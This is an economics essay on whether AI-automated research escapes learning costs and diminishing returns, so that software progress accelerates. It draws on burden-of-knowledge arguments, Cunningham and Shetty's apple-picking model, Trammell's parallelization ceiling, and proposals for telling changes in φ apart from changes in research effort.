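The main argument that φ would rise builds on a 2009 study by Benjamin Jones, which found that inventors were starting later, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. He put this down to the growing amount each generation has to learn, which he called the burden of knowledge.

Years spent studying are not spent on research, narrow specialists can miss connections between fields, and teams spend time coordinating. If these drawbacks grow with A, they make φ lower than it would otherwise be.

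AI systems could avoid much of this. A company can train a model on the literature once and then run a million copies without training each one separately. In his 2025 paper, Benjamin Jones adds that one person can know only a shrinking share of what humanity knows, so AI's ability to draw on many fields at once may overcome a limit on human creativity. He points to AI tools that propose new materials and new ways of synthesising chemicals.

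Trammell and Korinek describe a related argument by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl. If new ideas are combinations of old ones, ideas may get harder to find partly because the human brain can't consider large combinations at once. AI models that keep getting larger might not have this limit, in which case β would be lower for them than for people.

### What removing the cost of learning would do

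Suppose a research career lasts 40 years, and a researcher spends the first 10 learning what others already know. If a 1 percent rise in A lengthens the learning by 0.9 percent, or 0.09 years, the 30 years left for research shrink by 0.3 percent. Research time is then roughly proportional to A^(−0.3).

Suppose also that λ is 1 and the discoveries themselves get neither easier nor harder. With N researchers,

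Ȧ = δ·(N·A^(−0.3)) = δ·N·A^(−0.3)

An economist who counted researchers would find a φ of −0.3, which makes r equal to 1/1.3, or 0.77. For AI researchers that had nothing to learn, φ would be 0 and r would be 1. Fully automated software research would then improve software at a constant percentage rate instead of slowing down. (If λ were below 1, learning costs would have a smaller effect on φ, because they reduce research effort and so enter with the exponent λ.)

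Learning would probably still take some resources, since somebody has to train the model. Suppose training takes 10 percent of a company's fixed stock of computing, and a 1 percent rise in A raises the computing needed for training by 0.9 percent. The computing left for research then falls by 0.1 percent, so φ is −0.1 and r is 0.91. Every copy of an agent also has to catch up separately on whatever researchers have discovered since the model was trained.

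A one-time reduction in the time needed to learn existing knowledge would change only δ. Suppose AI tutors increased the time people had left for research by 20 percent, whatever the level of A. Research time would be 1.2·N·A^(−0.3), and the 1.2 would multiply δ. Technology would grow 20 percent faster at any given level of A, but a tenfold rise in A would still halve research time. φ rises only if learning time stops growing with knowledge or grows more slowly.

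Most of the measured fall in research productivity probably has causes other than the burden of learning, though specialisation and teamwork may add to that burden. Between 1930 and 2015, American TFP roughly quadrupled. With φ at −2.1, that cuts the new knowledge each researcher adds by a factor of about 18 (4^2.1). If learning time were the whole cause, someone who had 30 years for research in 1930 would have had less than two in 2015.

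### Problems that are hard for everyone

If those causes lie in the problems themselves, automated researchers would face them too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

The paper also shows how progress can stall when AI can improve only part of a process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 to 55, but another cuts it only to 50.5. AI research would look badly fished out when measured over the whole process, even if the second step kept getting easier to improve.

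Someone who expects φ to rise could reply that the difficulty of a discovery depends partly on who is looking for it. A combination of twenty chemicals that no person would think of trying might be obvious to an AI system. This is a good reason to expect a burst of discoveries when AI systems start work on a field, but a weaker reason to expect φ to rise, because φ depends on whether each discovery makes the next one easier, and the new discoveries could run out too.

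### The apple tree

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, take the metaphor of low-hanging fruit literally. People can reach every apple on a tree but pick slowly. AI agents pick faster and more cheaply but can reach only the lowest share, h, of the apples. The share of apples left on the tree is

h·e^(−p_H·x_H − p_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−p_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p_H and p_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is the apples both can reach, and the second is the apples only people can reach.

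Suppose agents can reach the lower half of the tree, which starts with 100 apples. Let one dose of effort be the amount that people or agents need to pick 63 percent of the apples still within their reach, leaving 37 percent (e^(−1) ≈ 0.37). The last column shows how many doses of human effort would leave as few apples as the agents do.

| Doses | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agents only | Agents' work in human doses |
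|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 68 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5 | 52 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 50 | 0.69 |

No amount of agent effort is worth more than 0.69 human doses. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, but "two agents are not as good as two humans". A new generation of agents that reached three-quarters of the tree would raise the limit to 1.39 human doses. Progress therefore jumps with each generation of AI and then returns to the pace that people can sustain.

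Cunningham and Shetty show that their model agrees with the idea production function as long as only people do the research. But agents' effort has sharply diminishing returns, and no single value of φ can describe both people and agents. The level of technology, A, is not enough to tell how many easy improvements are left. If people had optimised one program and agents had optimised another to the same efficiency, new agents would improve the first a great deal and the second hardly at all.

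Their evidence includes a public competition to train a small language model in the shortest time. Over 77 records since May 2024, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 percent, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1 percent each. In a separate experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a training program over two days. It found about 20 that helped, all of which Karpathy had missed, for a combined gain of around 11 percent. The agents improved on people's work, but with small adjustments.

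These examples are from before April 2026, and newer agents can probably reach higher. In the model, if agents work on AI itself, the apples they pick make the next generation taller. Suppose each extra centimetre of reach brings 2 more apples within range, and each apple adds 0.6 centimetres to the next generation's reach. Each centimetre then leads to 1.2 more, so each generation gains more reach than the one before for as long as the tree stays that dense. Whether it does depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents, which nobody has measured.

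Cunningham and Shetty describe this part of their work as "just a proof of concept". They also leave out the possibility that a human discovery puts more improvements within the agents' reach. Muon may be an example, since a new training method has settings that agents can tune. If such discoveries are common, agents and people together would face a higher φ than the model implies.

### A million copies of the same researcher

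Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. If agents keep trying the same ideas, doubling their number less than doubles the knowledge they add, so λ is low.

There is some evidence that human scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a study by Hao and colleagues of papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 percent. The difference in output may partly reflect which scientists chose to adopt AI. The paper also reports an example in the other direction. After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes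 of proteins, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure was previously unknown.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), Trammell's main argument is that research takes time because some steps must follow others. He imagines a robot factory that can hire any number of today's engineers. Its productivity still won't double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. AI research also has sequential steps. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so a second set of chips allows a second run but does not finish the first one sooner.

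In the standard equation, output grows without limit as researchers are added. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much. Trammell replaces L with either the available research effort or the most effort that can be used with current tools for dividing and coordinating work, whichever is smaller. Once the available effort exceeds that ceiling, extra researchers add nothing, so λ is in effect 0.

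The ceiling rises as tools improve. Its effect depends on how fast it rises compared with the number of automated researchers, which doubles whenever A doubles. The next table assumes that φ is 0.5 and λ is 1 below the ceiling, and that the ceiling limits research throughout.

| Useful researchers after A doubles | Growth rate after A doubles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.41 | accelerates as in the standard model |
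| × 1.68 | × 1.19 | accelerates more slowly |
| × 1.41 | × 1 | grows at a constant rate |
| × 1.19 | × 0.84 | slows down |

φ is the same in every row. Discoveries are no harder to make in the last row than in the first, but fewer of the available researchers can work on them at once.

Trammell concedes that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records. He expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once, and he doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent an explosion. Developers could also train copies to think differently from one another. Trammell and Korinek add that a company can build larger AI systems instead of more of them, while human research grows only by adding people, so λ could be higher for AI than for people.

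Past data can't show how high the ceiling is. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a shortage of ways to use them, so research has rarely reached the ceiling.

### What the companies' figures show

Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. This estimate describes who does the work, so it is evidence about L and f, the share of tasks automated, but not about φ.

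A 26 percent share might not produce a visible speed-up. If the research tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, and the staff whom Claude frees move to the other 74 percent, research effort rises by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. With λ at 0.5, the growth rate of software efficiency rises by a factor of 1.16, so a company whose efficiency had been tripling every year would see it rise 3.6-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists published estimates of the yearly gain that range from 1.5-fold for the first stage of training at small scale to 10-fold for the whole process. Because the estimates vary so widely, a change from 3-fold to 3.6-fold would not be noticeable.

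Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Writing code may not have been what held research back, or the extra effort may only have offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Agents may also have found the easy improvements and then stopped. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the October report may already be out of date.

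A clear speed-up would not show that φ had risen. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that each improvement can take more work than the last even while progress speeds up in calendar time. This happens whenever the amount of work grows fast enough.

### Telling a change in φ from a change in effort

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates two ways in which better software speeds up research. The first is φ, the direct effect of existing knowledge on new knowledge. The second is that better software makes AI systems more capable, so they contribute more research. If the two effects add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even without growth in people or computing.

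The paper roughly calibrates the second effect using reports of how much AI helps engineers. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-unit rise in AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. The figure has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents and has been rising recently. METR, which employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says the link from AI capabilities to the rate of software progress is the least certain part of the model (METR 2026).

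The calibration can't detect a change in φ because it assumes that past discoveries affect human and automated research effort in the same way. The paper makes this assumption so that it can apply data on human research to AI. But it also proposes a measurement that could test the assumption once automated research has run for long enough. The measurement is the usual ratio of software growth to growth in research effort, except that effort includes the computing that runs AI researchers.

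Suppose a company's staff and experiments grow by 110 percent a year and its software by 85 percent (both as continuous rates), so returns are 0.77. Then the company automates much of its research, and software growth rises to 110 percent while staff and experiments grow as before. Two explanations fit:

| | Growth of all research effort | Growth of software | Returns | φ if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
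| Before automation | 110% | 85% | 0.77 | −0.3 |
| Agents add effort | 143% | 110% | 0.77 | −0.3 |
| Agents escape learning costs | 110% | 110% | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in how much effort the agents contributed. No public data show how much computing power companies use to run AI for research, so outsiders can't yet tell the two apart. The paper asks companies to publish that figure, along with the growth of their software efficiency, their spending on staff and experiments, and the share of technical advances that AI produced.

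Even complete figures would leave two problems. Returns equal λ/(1 − φ), so they would rise even with φ unchanged if agents duplicated less work than people. And right after a surge in effort, the ratio would understate returns, because software growth takes time to catch up. In this example, half of the gap would close in roughly half a year, or in about two years if λ were 0.3.

Experiments could separate λ from φ. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. All the groups would start from the same level of technology, so differences in their progress would mostly reflect λ and the ceiling on parallel work.

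To measure φ, researchers could start the same number of agents from different versions of a program, such as those from 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the agents' gains shrank more slowly from one version to the next than people's gains had, φ would be higher for agents. But agents trained in 2026 have probably read about the improvements that people made after 2024. They could repeat those improvements from memory when starting from the 2024 version, which would make the early gains look too large and φ too low. To avoid this, researchers would need a program whose history is not public, or models trained only on text from before the improvements.
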